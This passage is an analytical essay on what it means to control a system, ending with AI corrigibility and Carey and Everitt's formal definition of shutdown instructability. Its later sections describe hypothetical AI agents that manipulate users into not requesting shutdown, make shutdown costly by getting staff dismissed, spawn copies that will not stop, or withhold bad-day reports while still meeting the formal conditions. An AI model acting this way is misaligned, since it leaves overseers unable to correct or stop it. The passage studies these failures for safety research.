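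This procedure is an intervention, and it relies on modularity. If replacing the signals also rewired automaton 3, the result would describe a different network. Any claim about what a controller could do with a system likewise assumes that the system would still obey the same rules if she did it.

### A horse, a car, a thermostat and an economy

A rider who turns a horse with the rein meets all three conditions. The horse supplies nearly all the energy and holds the new course without a struggle. It keeps choosing its own footing, and at the end of the ride it can still do what horses do. A horse that bolts fails the persistence condition, and one starved into docility fails the function condition. Modularity can fail more slowly. If the rider jerks the rein hard enough for months, the horse may learn to ignore it, even though each turn worked at the time.

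A modular change can still break a system. Cutting a car's brake lines, for example, is a lasting change. It is also modular because it replaces only one mechanism, the link from the pedal to the brakes, and leaves the engine and steering as they were. Yet the car no longer works properly because it can't brake.

The thermostat is a less obvious case. A guest who finds the room too warm holds her hand around the sensor, so that it reads 4 degrees too high. The first rule becomes S = T + 4, and with the dial at 20 the valve now opens only when the room falls below 16. As long as she keeps her hand there, the room stays at about 16, the same temperature the tenant got by using the dial. The other two rules still hold, but the thermostat no longer keeps the room at the temperature on the dial, and anyone else who sets it to 20 will get 16.

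Economic policy provides a famous case in which the regularity itself gives way. Economists had noticed that years of high inflation tended also to be years of high output and employment. One simple model of this, associated with Robert Lucas, is

y = b(π − πᵉ)

where y is output above its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect prices to rise by 2% a year. Whenever inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal, and after enough such years the records suggest that two extra points of inflation will buy one point of output. The government therefore adopts 4% as its policy. If people go on expecting 2% for a while, the policy works at first. Once they expect 4%, the bracket is zero, output is back to normal, and inflation is still 4%. Repeating the trick takes 6%, and then 8%. If people foresee the policy from the beginning,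 even the first year brings no gain.

Lucas argued in 1976 that it is naive to predict the effects of a new policy entirely from historical data, because the decision rules behind the data may change with the policy. If a government keeps inflation higher to increase output, for example, the extra inflation persists but the extra output doesn't. The economy keeps functioning, so the failure is easy to miss. The critique has limits, since the equation linking output to unexpected inflation holds throughout. Only the simpler connection between inflation and output disappears, because it depended on people being surprised. A developer who treats a phrase as a sign that an AI model is about to misbehave faces the same risk if she trains the model to avoid the phrase, because the model may stop using it and still misbehave.

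### Controlling something that chooses

The people in Lucas's economy undid the policy because they had their own aims and adjusted to it. A controller can also use such aims. Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation can control its members indirectly, through constraints and incentives. Lorini and Sartor's *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* provides a formal language for this kind of control.

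In STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), each agent has a set of choices at a given moment, and each choice rules out some possible futures. An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every future that the agent's choice leaves open, whatever the others choose at that moment. This is close to Garrabrant's notion of ensuring an outcome, and it is too strict for influence, because the person being influenced can nearly always do something perverse. Lorini and Sartor therefore add operators for how one agent's choices affect another's rational choices. Roughly, A influences B to bring something about if A's choice guarantees that whatever B then rationally does, given B's preferences, will bring it about.

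Suppose an office manager decides whether to charge for parking. One employee likes driving with free parking best, then the train, then driving with paid parking, and the bus least. She picks her favourite of the available options, so she drives if parking is free and takes the train if it isn't. The manager can therefore get her to drive or take the train, but not the bus, because she always prefers the train to it. Her preferences limit the outcomes he can bring about, much as the range of the valve limited the tenant.

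The parking charge also meets the conditions for support. It works as long as it is in place, her ranking of the options stays the same, and she still gets to work. If the manager hid her car keys instead, she would also take the train, but she would spend the evening looking for the keys.

The logic doesn't show whether the manager is right about her preferences. If she prefers paid parking to the train, the charge costs her money and changes nothing else. She might also refuse the train on principle, or out of irritation with him. In terms of Cartesian frames, the influence operators exclude the columns in which she acts against her own preferences. The manager needs evidence that she won't act that way, just as the operator of the purchasing system needed evidence for her assumption.

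The manager doesn't need to know anything about the employee's brain. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains why in terms of "control variables". An intention makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted on it in similar circumstances. An exact state of the person's neurons is too specific to play this role. The paper also says that an AI system whose actions vary systematically with its goals and representations would be easier to explain than one whose behaviour looks like the opaque result of low-level processes. It would presumably also be easier to influence for anyone who knew its goals.

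tsvibt describes longer chains, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The examples of such transmitted control include a general who gives orders to a commander who gives orders to privates, and a programmer who rewrites a function so that it behaves differently wherever other code uses it. Somebody who merely makes the function run faster transmits almost nothing, since the rest of the program gets the same answers as before.

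An element can transmit control by setting the criterion that another element will apply, which tsvibt calls criterial delegation. If the criterion is an outcome to aim at, this is goal delegation. The operator of a purchasing system delegates a criterion when she sets a spending limit, and a goal when she tells it to have paper in the building by Friday. tsvibt defines "cybernetic control" as criterial delegation by an element that is mostly superior to its delegate, meaning that its own control is stronger, broader and more inventive. If it were superior in every way, it would have no reason to delegate. Setting a thermostat and regulating an industry are both examples. Making a request of a free person is not cybernetic control, because she can refuse.

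A controller may also keep its delegate inferior by weakening it, threatening it or cutting it off from whole areas of activity. tsvibt calls this domination and says it makes the delegate more predictable and less of a threat. A more ambitious delegate is harder to dominate, because escape would serve more of its purposes. Domination can secure persistence but tends to impair function, because a system too weak to resist an adjustment may also be too weak to do its work. tsvibt admits that the definitions rest on unanalysed words such as "makes" and "determines", and that under some of them, a message that changes someone's beliefs counts as controlling that person. The definitions are more useful for describing how control passes along a chain than for deciding whether any control exists.

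Delegating a goal also makes modularity harder to check. Winning distinguishes closed-ended controllers, which have a fixed relation between input and output, from open-ended ones, which others rely on to select the appropriate response and to select it because it is appropriate. A thermostat is closed-ended, so one can write down its rules and see whether they have changed. The operator who asks for paper by Friday relies on the purchasing system to find a way to get it, and she may have no list of the system's rules to compare with an earlier one.

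When both parties choose, each can control the other. In *Social Control* (1992), an exchange among control theorists published in Closed Loop, Rick Marken gives his own job as an example. The company controls what he does, he controls how much money he gets, and the arrangement works because both are willing. Principia Cybernetica Web treats such cases as two separate one-way control relations. This seems right, and it means that the employee who takes the train because of the parking charge hasn't given up control of herself. The charge is one of the causes of her choice, but she still made it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, insists that causation and control are different things, and describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself.

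### Corrigibility as being a good tool

Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers without interfering. Some have proposed that a system is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool, like a screwdriver. Tools are appealing as a model for AI partly because they don't choose anything.

The argument starts from the way people plan, leaving gaps to fill in later. Someone who decides to decorate her flat with paintings, for example, can work out afterwards how to attach them to the wall. A tool makes it easy to fill many similar gaps, but only if using it doesn't disrupt the rest of the plan. Since people use a tool for many purposes, this has to hold for many different plans. A screwdriver that shot flames from its handle would turn screws but would be no use in a wooden house. Pearl's modularity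 condition requires that the controller's adjustment leave the rest of the system intact. A good tool is modular in a second sense, because using it leaves the rest of the controller's plans intact.

Good tools also let their users see what is happening and correct it. A drill that gives no sign when the torque suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. The proponents regard this ability to see and correct as something nearly every task requires, rather than as part of the definition of a tool.

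The proposal explains why seemingly unrelated features, such as few side effects, no long-range aims and openness to correction, might belong together. But it depends on what counts as a side effect, which depends on how people divide problems into parts, and its proponents say that nobody has yet characterised how they do so. The proponents also disagree about whether the tool's own workings should be modular and easy to inspect, which is unnecessary for a screwdriver but which the overseer of a capable AI system might want.

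The proposal also leaves the user to decide what she wants. On this view, "work out what I should want, and do it" isn't a task for a tool. Neither is "solve alignment", because the user doesn't understand the problem well enough to separate out smaller tasks. The proponents accept this consequence. A more serious difficulty is that a screwdriver can't resist being put down, whereas a corrigible AI system would be able to resist and wouldn't. The comparison with tools doesn't explain how to build such a system. It also doesn't address unauthorized use, since a screwdriver works for anyone who picks it up.

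### What a learning system would otherwise have done

Support requires the system to go on working "as it otherwise would", which has to be judged against a baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters for the thermostat, because its rules stay the same from year to year. But Winning points out that organisms continually rebuild and repair their own structures and modify them to suit new circumstances. Many visual systems adjust their sensitivity roughly in inverse proportion to the background light (Weber's law), which lets human eyes work across ten orders of magnitude of brightness. An eye that becomes half as sensitive when the light doubles has changed, but it is still working as it should.

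Learning makes the problem worse because it shifts the normal range. In Closed Loop's *A (Control) Engineer among the Psychologists*, Izhak Bar-Kana, who works on adaptive control, describes a pursuer that speeds up as its target gets faster. After a while, a situation that used to be extreme becomes normal, and a learning system identifies it as normal.

Suppose a trainer spends a year teaching a young horse to carry a rider. By the end it turns at a touch, has grown stronger, and no longer bolts at loud noises. Whether the trainer controlled the horse or turned it into a different animal depends on the comparison:

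| Baseline | What has to stay the same | Verdict on the year's training |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier state | Everything else about the horse, as it was at the start | Not control, since the horse is stronger and calmer |
| The untouched course | Everything else, as it would have become without training | Growth is allowed, but the new calm counts against control |
| The normal range of the kind | The horse's place among ordinary horses | Control |
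| The job | The work the owner wants from the horse | Control, if the horse does that work |
| The way of learning | How the horse learns from experience | Control, unless the training dulled its capacity to learn |

The earlier state is the easiest baseline to check, and it suits machines that don't change by themselves. It is too strict for anything that learns or grows, since over a year the horse would fail the comparison even if the trainer never went near it. Comparing the horse only with how it was the day before is less strict, but small losses can then add up without anyone noticing. A system that loses 5% of some ability at each adjustment, which may look tolerable every time, has only about 36% of it left after twenty.

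The most literal reading of "as it otherwise would" is how the system would have behaved if nobody had adjusted it. Nobody can observe this for a trained horse, because the same horse can't also go untrained. Developers can come closer with an AI model by copying it, adjusting one copy and leaving the other alone. If the model keeps learning in use, both copies also need comparable experience. Even with a perfect comparison, it would be perverse to count every difference against the person who made the adjustment. A vet who cures a lame horse, for example, changes how it would otherwise have walked.

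Dennett's definition relies on the normal range of the kind, which handles the vet example. It has trouble with new kinds of system, which have no population of ordinary examples, and with populations whose members are mostly damaged. If most owners broke their horses' spirits, a broken spirit would be normal. One can avoid this by using the system's job, or what it ought to be able to do, as the baseline, but then somebody has to write the job description. Winning notes that ideas such as a normal range or a set-point already sound normative, and nobody has the standing to write down what a person or a wild animal is for. A careless description also misses damage, as when it mentions only a car's engine and the brakes have been cut.

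How a system learns is a promising baseline for judging adjustments to systems that adapt. Weber's law continues to hold as the eye's sensitivity changes, and one could similarly ask a trainer to change what a horse has learned but not how it learns. By this baseline, the policy in Lucas's economy did not break the system, because people formed their expectations from experience both before and after it. The policy failed only because its effect did not last. The baseline does not help when the adjustment is meant to change how the system learns, or when the system itself changes how it learns.

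Shepherd faces a similar choice when deciding which circumstances to include in his measure of control, and he calls a set well-selected if it enables an interesting measure. Purposes can also guide the choice of baseline, but a controller who chooses it after seeing the result can nearly always find one by which she succeeded. For a system that learns, it seems safest to make a dated record beforehand of what the system can do, list the work it must still be able to do afterwards, and compare the adjusted system with an untouched copy if one exists. The copy is particularly important for AI models, because training aimed at one behaviour can change others that nobody thought to list.

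## Serving the controller's goals

A system can keep an adjustment and work correctly without serving the controller's goals. For example, a traveller's alarm clock might ring at the time she set, but after her flight has left.

Chin and colleagues define a person or group as having control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and can achieve those goals reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states if more than one would do.

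The definition starts from the controller's goals because command over things is often not enough to achieve them. For example, a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook. The definition is also meant to cover school teachers and governing parties, who have no physical mechanism, such as a valve, to operate.

The standards for "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on the circumstances and on whoever sets the goal. An engineer may want equipment to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may only want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. This makes the definition flexible, but two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether someone is in control because one has a stricter standard.

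### A function of goals and means

Chin and colleagues summarise their idea in a function of two variables:

f(g, s): {all goals} × {all systems} → {yes, no}

Here g is a goal, and s is whatever a person uses to reach it. s is called a system, although it need not be something she wants to change. For the tenant, g might be a room at 20 degrees and s a boiler with a working thermostat. The function gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and s is likely enough to achieve it. It gives "yes" for 20 degrees with the boiler, but "no" for 20 degrees with a candle or 100 degrees with the boiler. A "yes" doesn't guarantee success, since the boiler may break down tomorrow.

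The function yields two notions of control:

- A person is in control of a goal g if f(g, s) = yes for some s available to her.
- A person is in control, without further qualification, if f(g, s) = yes for every pair (g, s) she takes up.

Being in control of a particular goal resembles ensuring an outcome in Garrabrant's sense, except that the means only have to work reliably, rather than work no matter what the environment does. Someone can therefore be in control of a goal despite a remote chance that a meteor strike will stop them from achieving it.

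The unqualified notion oddly implies that a prisoner who has given up wanting anything except his daily walk is fully in control, while an inventor who takes on hard projects with poor tools is not. Chin and colleagues would probably resist this, because they count being unable to set goals in some area of life as a partial loss of control. But then a person's control depends on the goals she could achieve if she adopted them, as well as on the goals she has. These achievable goals form something like a reachable set, which is very small for the prisoner.

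### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things that being in control requires. A delivery company, which they use as an example throughout, shows what each involves:

- Setting goals: the company has to be able to set plausible goals and replace those that fail. If bad weather closes a road, it can send the goods another way, or cancel the delivery if the alternatives cost too much.
- A control loop: it has to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again.
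- Requisite variety: it needs enough capacity to cope with the disturbances it meets.
- Goal alignment: its drivers' goals have to fit its own wherever the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar makes no difference to the company, but a plan to steal the parcels does.

Incentives can bring the drivers' goals closer to the company's, but they have to be tied to something the company can measure. Suppose the company pays a bonus for delivering all the day's parcels and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can then scan the barcode and keep the parcel. Both the alignment and the control loop fail, because the company is sensing scans instead of deliveries and has no reason to intervene.

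One pass through the loop may be enough for a simple task. An archer looks, decides and shoots, and a good one hits the target reliably even though she can't correct the arrow after she lets it go. Chin and colleagues also hold that whoever makes the decisions must have a good model of the environment, and they cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the theorem covers only optimal control. It describes the simplest of the best possible regulators and doesn't show that an adequate one needs a model. The thermostat, which needs no model of the air currents, fits this narrower reading.

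### Who is in control, and at what level

If a driver steals the company's truck and the goods in it, he is in control and the company isn't. A claim about loss of control therefore has to specify who lost it. Chin and colleagues add that it also has to specify a level, because people pursue some goals for the sake of others. The company can have its parcels delivered on time without deciding how the driver handles the truck. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock without controlling each sheep. In terms of the function, a person can control g but not h, even when h is one of the steps toward g.

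The levels also help describe how bad a loss of control is. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew lost the ship. The captain also lost his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but they reached America alive, so they kept control of the goals that mattered most to them.

Chin and colleagues therefore depart from the working definition. They require people to control the things they care about, such as the food supply, their friendships and the quality of the products they buy, but not AI systems themselves. People could keep control of these things without being able to direct the AI. They could also lose it without any AI gaining control. If people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI, for example, judges may no longer be able to do their work.

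### Needs met by a system nobody can adjust

Imagine a scientist who spends the winter alone at a polar station, where an automatic kitchen serves lunch at one o'clock every day. The kitchen is sealed, so nobody can switch it off or change the menu or the time. The food suits her, and the kitchen has never failed.

Under the working definition, she has no control over the kitchen, since she can't adjust any part of it. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on her goal. If she wants lunch to arrive at one, it will arrive whatever she does, so she doesn't control it. If she wants to finish a long experiment by spring, the kitchen is part of her means, but the experiment still takes work, and she can be in control of finishing it. She may therefore control nearly everything she cares about while depending on a machine she can't change. Most people depend in the same way on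 a power grid they can't adjust, and it would be strange to say they have no control over their lives.

The difficulty comes when her goals change. Halfway through the winter she develops a nut allergy, and every lunch contains nuts. If the station has a store of tinned food, she still has control over getting a lunch she can eat, because she can use the tins instead. If it doesn't, she has lost control of that goal, even though the kitchen works as it did before. Being able to adjust a system is useful partly because people don't know in advance what they will want from it.

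Her kitchen might or might not be adjustable, and it might or might not serve her goal of a lunch without nuts, which gives four cases:

| | Serves her goal | Doesn't serve her goal |
|---|---|---|
| She can adjust it | She chooses from several dishes, some without nuts | She chooses from several dishes, all with nuts |
| Nobody can adjust it | Every lunch is the same, without nuts | Every lunch is the same, with nuts |

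Under the working definition, she has control only in the kitchen that lets her choose a dish without nuts. NIST's glossary entry requires only that the system reach a prescribed value, so by that definition she controls both adjustable kitchens, since in each she orders a dish and gets it. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that A controls B if A can influence B so as to achieve the states A desires. In this example, their definition gives the same result as the working definition, but it would also count as control if she got her lunch by wrecking the kitchen.

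Under Chin and colleagues' definition, she has control in the adjustable kitchen with suitable dishes. In the sealed kitchen with suitable food, she doesn't control whether lunch arrives, but she can control whatever she uses it for. Neither of the kitchens with nuts in everything gives her control over getting a safe lunch, though she may still have that control if there are tins in the store. The table alone isn't enough to determine whether she has control, because the definition considers all the means she has rather than one system.

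An operator can easily mistake the adjustable kitchen that serves only nuts for a controlled one. A company's settings for the tone, length and language of its chatbot's answers may all work while customers still get wrong answers. The sealed kitchen with suitable food corresponds to an AI system that does what people want but cannot be changed. People who relied on such a system would have to get their goals right the first time or have another way of meeting them later.

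### One command to a car

Many systems fall between those that only carry out choices from a fixed list and those that nobody can instruct. A person tells the system something, and the system works out the rest. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" The last column of the table shows how much each response leaves up to the passenger.

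| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Whether, when and where it stops |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | Whether it stops, and roughly when |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because she probably wants a toilet | The purpose of the stop, if the inference is right |
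| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for a command, because a workout would do her good | Nothing |

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe most of these as layers. Under implicit control, the system applies common sense to the literal command, and under aligned control it also infers what the person intends. Under delegated control, the system decides what would be best for her in the long run.

The passenger has less influence at each step. Suppose she asks the car to stop because she has seen a friend standing beside a broken-down van. Under explicit control, the car stops next to the friend, at the risk of a crash. Under implicit control, she may have to walk back a few hundred metres. Under aligned control, the car takes her to a rest stop that could be miles away, because it acts on the most likely reason for such a request, and hers is unusual. Under delegated control, her request makes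 no difference. In Kelley's terms, the result goes from being highly sensitive to the passenger's aim to not being sensitive to it at all.

This isn't always a loss. When the system infers her goal correctly, aligned control gets her to the toilet she wanted after a few words, and she doesn't need to know where the next rest stop is. She has less say over the car's movements but more success with her goal, so she is better off by Chin and colleagues' definition. But the inference is only useful if it follows what she wants, and a system could also make its inferences correct by changing what she wants.

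Yampolskiy says that the AI is in control under delegated control, but his classification does not cover what happens when the passenger objects. If the car sets off for the gym, she has a veto only if it turns round when she says no. The car might also interpret her objection instead of obeying it. A car that reads "stop" as a request for a toilet might read "no, not the gym" as the reluctance of someone who badly needs exercise. To keep a veto, the passenger needs at least one command that the car takes nearly literally and can carry out safely.

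Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, draws a bleaker conclusion. People who stay in control may give unsafe or malicious orders, and people who hand over the decisions no longer have control, so neither choice provides both control and safety. But the car example suggests that people can trade small amounts of control for safety. Under implicit control, the passenger gives up a few hundred metres of precision and avoids a crash. Yampolskiy also remarks that if a random user can control an AI, "you are not controlling it". Chin and colleagues make the same point about the stolen truck, and the passenger's control over the car may likewise reduce its owner's.

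### What a person can do with the system

Another way to judge whether an AI system serves people's goals is by what they can do with it, which one proposal calls the system's effectiveness. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person using X can do everything she could do using Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if she can also do at least one thing faster.

The proposal is a response to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition doesn't specify whose goals these are, so a system that pursued a single goal of its own with great skill in any environment would count as intelligent but be of little use to anyone who wanted something else. Effectiveness is roughly intelligence that people can control.

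When the AI does all the work, effectiveness splits into the system's intelligence and its controllability. If a person could convey her goals perfectly, her success would depend only on the system's ability to achieve them, so any further shortfall must come from conveying them badly. Suppose she conveys 80% of her tasks correctly, which reflects the system's controllability, and the system completes 90% of those, which reflects its intelligence. If a misunderstood task never succeeds by accident, she gets about 72% of what she wants.

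The split fails when the person does part of the work herself. For example, one translation program might mark every doubtful passage, while another marks nothing but makes fewer mistakes. A professional translator may finish sooner with the first, because she can go straight to the marked passages instead of checking every line. Someone who doesn't know the original language can't correct either draft and is better off with fewer mistakes. The two users rank the programs in opposite orders, so multiplying two fixed scores for each program can't give the right ranking for both.

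Treating the translator and her program as a single system, and asking how well a client can use it, might not restore the split. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is the ability to achieve goals, and if the translator can't get the program to pursue her goals fully, it isn't clear what goals the pair has.

The comparison is also so strict that most pairs of systems will have no ranking. A system that is faster than another at 999 tasks and slower at one is not "at least as effective". A fair test must also specify what the person may use without the system. For example, an image classifier that was a great advance in 2012 adds nothing for someone who can now download a better one for free.

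Using a system can also change the person. Chin and colleagues describe research by Liu and co-authors in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. If "the same person without X" means a user who has lost the assistant, the assistant looks more effective partly because it has left her less able to work without it. A better comparison would be with people who have never relied on it.

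Effectiveness doesn't show that a system is safe. A very effective system will be just as useful to someone with a destructive purpose, and a system that nobody can use may still pursue a destructive goal of its own.

### When control is worth having

The working definition doesn't require the controller's goals to be good. A slaveholder who gets what he wants from a slave has control, even though it is wrong for him to have it. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that people writing about AI tend to overlook this, because they treat more control as always better and value it mainly as a means to safety.

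Nyholm treats control as having several dimensions, including whether a thing follows a person's wishes, how well the person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Someone who had all of these fully, in a very wide range of circumstances, would have maximum control. In practice, they are often divided among different people. For example, an engineer may understand a system that only a manager has the authority to switch off.

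Whether control is good depends on who controls what. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, and Kant described it as part of a person's inner worth. People also admire a gymnast's control over her body or a violinist's over the violin, apart from any use it has. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, because it makes that person unfree.

Nyholm applies both judgements to AI. If a hospital uses an AI system to pursue its goals, one can see the system as an extension of the hospital's agency and controlling it as a form of self-control. Losing control of the system would be a failing even if nobody came to harm, a little like losing control of one's car while drunk. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but thinks that a robot that looks and behaves like a person can represent one. Wanting complete control over such a robot would then symbolise something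 wrong, much as violence against a lifelike robot can glamorise violence against people.

This creates a dilemma, because it may be unsafe not to control such a robot. Nyholm recommends against building humanlike robots without a strong reason. One such reason may be the experimental treatment of autistic children, for which the robot Kaspar is used. People who control such robots could at least signal that they find it distasteful to control something so like a person.

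The argument from symbolism is more relevant to how robots should look than to how much control people should have over them. It gives no reason to build a faceless warehouse robot without an off switch. Even for a lifelike robot, the safety of the people around it seems more important than what its off switch symbolizes.

Chin and colleagues mention Vacek's reply to Nyholm, which is that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Someone with complete control would have to settle every detail of what an AI did, and so would gain little from its ability to work things out. People don't want complete control over one another either, and even a domineering husband doesn't want to decide when his wife blinks.

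The reply also denies that considerable control over other people is always wrong. Nyholm allows that parents may control their children, and the same seems true of many working relationships. Most people would blame the head of a research team who made no effort to see that the work got done. The role limits the control, so an employer may check the quality of an employee's work but may not dictate her religion. Control over a humanlike robot might be acceptable within similar limits, set by the robot's job.

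This is convincing about complete control, but safety doesn't require complete control. The comparison with employment is less convincing, because employees agree to their jobs and can leave them. Children can't leave, but they grow out of their parents' control. If robots are not persons, these differences don't wrong them, and keeping control within a job description may also remove some of the unpleasant symbolism. If an AI system were a person, limiting its overseer's control to a job description would not be enough, because the system still couldn't resign.

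## Definitions of a person staying in control of an AI agent

An AI agent that pursues a goal over time may have reasons to stop its overseer from switching it off, since it will usually achieve more of that goal if it stays on. If it talks to its overseer, it can also affect whether she wants to switch it off. Soares and co-authors described corrigibility in 2015 with such systems in mind. In their description, a corrigible system should help people alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any systems it builds should be corrigible too.

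*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turns these requirements into a mathematical definition for the case of shutdown. It focuses on shutdown partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

### A chatbot and its off switch

Their example is a future chatbot that developers have trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the equations, which use five quantities:

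- L is what the user values. It is 1 if she is better off when the conversation continues and 0 if she isn't, with equal chances.
- M is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is her request, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "carry on". Without manipulation H = L, and with it H = 1 − L.
- S is 0 if the chatbot shuts down and 1 if it keeps running. The chatbot chooses S after seeing H.
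- U = S(2L − 1) is her utility. A welcome conversation is worth 1, an unwelcome one −1, and shutdown 0.

The chatbot's policy determines how well she does:

| Policy | When the chatbot runs | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | When she values it | 1/2 |
| Manipulate her and obey | When she doesn't value it | −1/2 |
| Ignore her and keep running | Always | 0 |
| Manipulate her and do the opposite of what she asks | When she values it | 1/2 |

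A definition of control has to distinguish the top and bottom policies because, although they give her the same utility, under the bottom one she can't stop the chatbot by asking it to.

In the general model, the agent makes one decision before the request and another after it. Shutdown is separate from the decision to obey, because the agent may already have started copies of itself that it can no longer stop. S is 0 only if those copies have shut down as well.

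### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user asks for shutdown, the system certainly shuts down.
- Vigilance: the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, her expected utility would be lower if the agent continued than if it shut down.
- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

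The "do" in the first condition is an intervention in Pearl's sense. It sets the request from outside, so obedience covers even requests the user would never make. Vigilance describes the user, but the agent has to behave so that she remains vigilant with probability 1. A vigilant user may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always asks for it is perfectly vigilant.

The definition therefore applies to an agent and a person together. The same agent might be shutdown instructable with an alert engineer but not with a tired one. The definition also concerns behaviour rather than intentions, so testers can apply it without looking inside the agent.

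In terms of the working definition, obedience ensures that one adjustment, stopping, persists, and vigilance and caution help ensure that it serves the user. These three conditions don't address whether the system keeps working after an adjustment, because stopping is the only adjustment they cover.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent does no harm on average. Their proof divides the user's possible situations by whether shutdown would be better than continuing, given what she knows.

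1. If shutdown would be better, a vigilant user asks for it and an obedient agent complies. She gets the utility of shutdown.
2. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for her as shutdown.
3. Her overall expected utility is therefore at least what she would get if the agent always shut down. By caution, that is at least 0.

The first step also shows that the system shuts down when it should, given the user's information. This result depends on obedience and vigilance but not caution.

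The purchasing system illustrates what caution adds. Suppose it saves the company 6 on 70% of days, and on the other 30% it orders the wrong goods and costs the company 20. The operator can tell which days are which. When she switches the system off, her staff buy supplies by hand, which is worth 0. If she is vigilant and the system is obedient, it is off on the bad days, and the company gains an average of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 per day.

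Now suppose the system has persuaded the company to dismiss those staff, so that the company loses 30 on a day without it. On a bad day, even a vigilant operator leaves the system running, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. The average falls to 4.2 − 6 = −1.8. The system would still stop at once if she told it to, but the dismissals it brought about have made stopping it the worse choice.

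Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose a bad day loses only 10, shutdown is again worth 0, and the system sends the same favorable report every day. The operator can't tell which days are bad, and letting the system run is worth 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 on average. Since this is more than 0, vigilance doesn't require her to ask for shutdown. The system therefore meets all three conditions while hiding the bad days from her. With honest reports, she could shut it down on those days and average 4.2. The system does her no harm on average, as Carey and Everitt prove, but she can no longer stop it on the days when she would want to.

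### Which earlier methods meet the definition

Carey and Everitt checked three existing methods against their definition. One, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding one. Before the request, the agent in effect plans as if no shutdown will happen, so it has no reason to stay able to shut down, and it may create other agents that won't shut down.

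Utility indifference meets a weaker version of the definition, which requires the agent to obey only requests that actually occur. This result requires four assumptions: the user stays vigilant under indifference, the agent can still obey regardless of its earlier actions, both possible requests always have some chance of occurring, and shutdown is never harmful on average.

Causal indifference makes the agent plan for either request as though someone outside the situation had set it, so it prepares for shutdown but gains nothing by influencing which one it receives. This method meets the full definition if an obedient policy exists, the user stays vigilant and the agent stays cautious under indifference.

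The assumption about vigilance can easily fail. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the user increases the agent's ordinary reward and sometimes stops her from asking for a shutdown she wants. Agents built by either method choose to manipulate her, giving her an average utility of −1/4, worse than shutdown. The agents have no incentive to change her request, but they change it as a side effect of pursuing their task.

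In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent's goal is to maximise its user's utility, which it must learn from her behaviour. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) shows why such an agent might not disable its off switch. Suppose the agent thinks a planned action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to its user, who knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 2 on average, because she will allow the action only if it is worth 4.

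*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the conditions this result depends on. The agent's uncertainty has to be well calibrated, and the human has to be rational enough for her decisions to be informative. For example, if the agent is 90% sure that the action is good and expects her to judge wrongly a third of the time, waiting is worth 2.2 and acting immediately is worth 3. An agent that can get the same information from another source may also prefer to disable the switch and consult that source before deciding.

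Carey and Everitt give an example in which a CIRL agent harms its operator because it misunderstands her. She wants one of three things, and the agent believes that manipulating her will make her name the next one on the list. It manipulates her and corrects for the shift it expects. If she still reports her wishes accurately, the agent always gives her the wrong thing, and her average utility is −2/3. An agent that didn't manipulate her and did what she asked would have given her a utility of 2/3, whether or not it was right about the effect of manipulation.

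Carey and Everitt's own method maximises a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It finds a policy that meets the definition whenever one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the user's true utility, so developers would need to know that utility to apply the method exactly, and if they knew it, they could build a system that maximised it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. Obedience doesn't require knowledge of anyone's values, but it does require a definition of shutdown, which is difficult to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents.

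### Whether the user could change her mind

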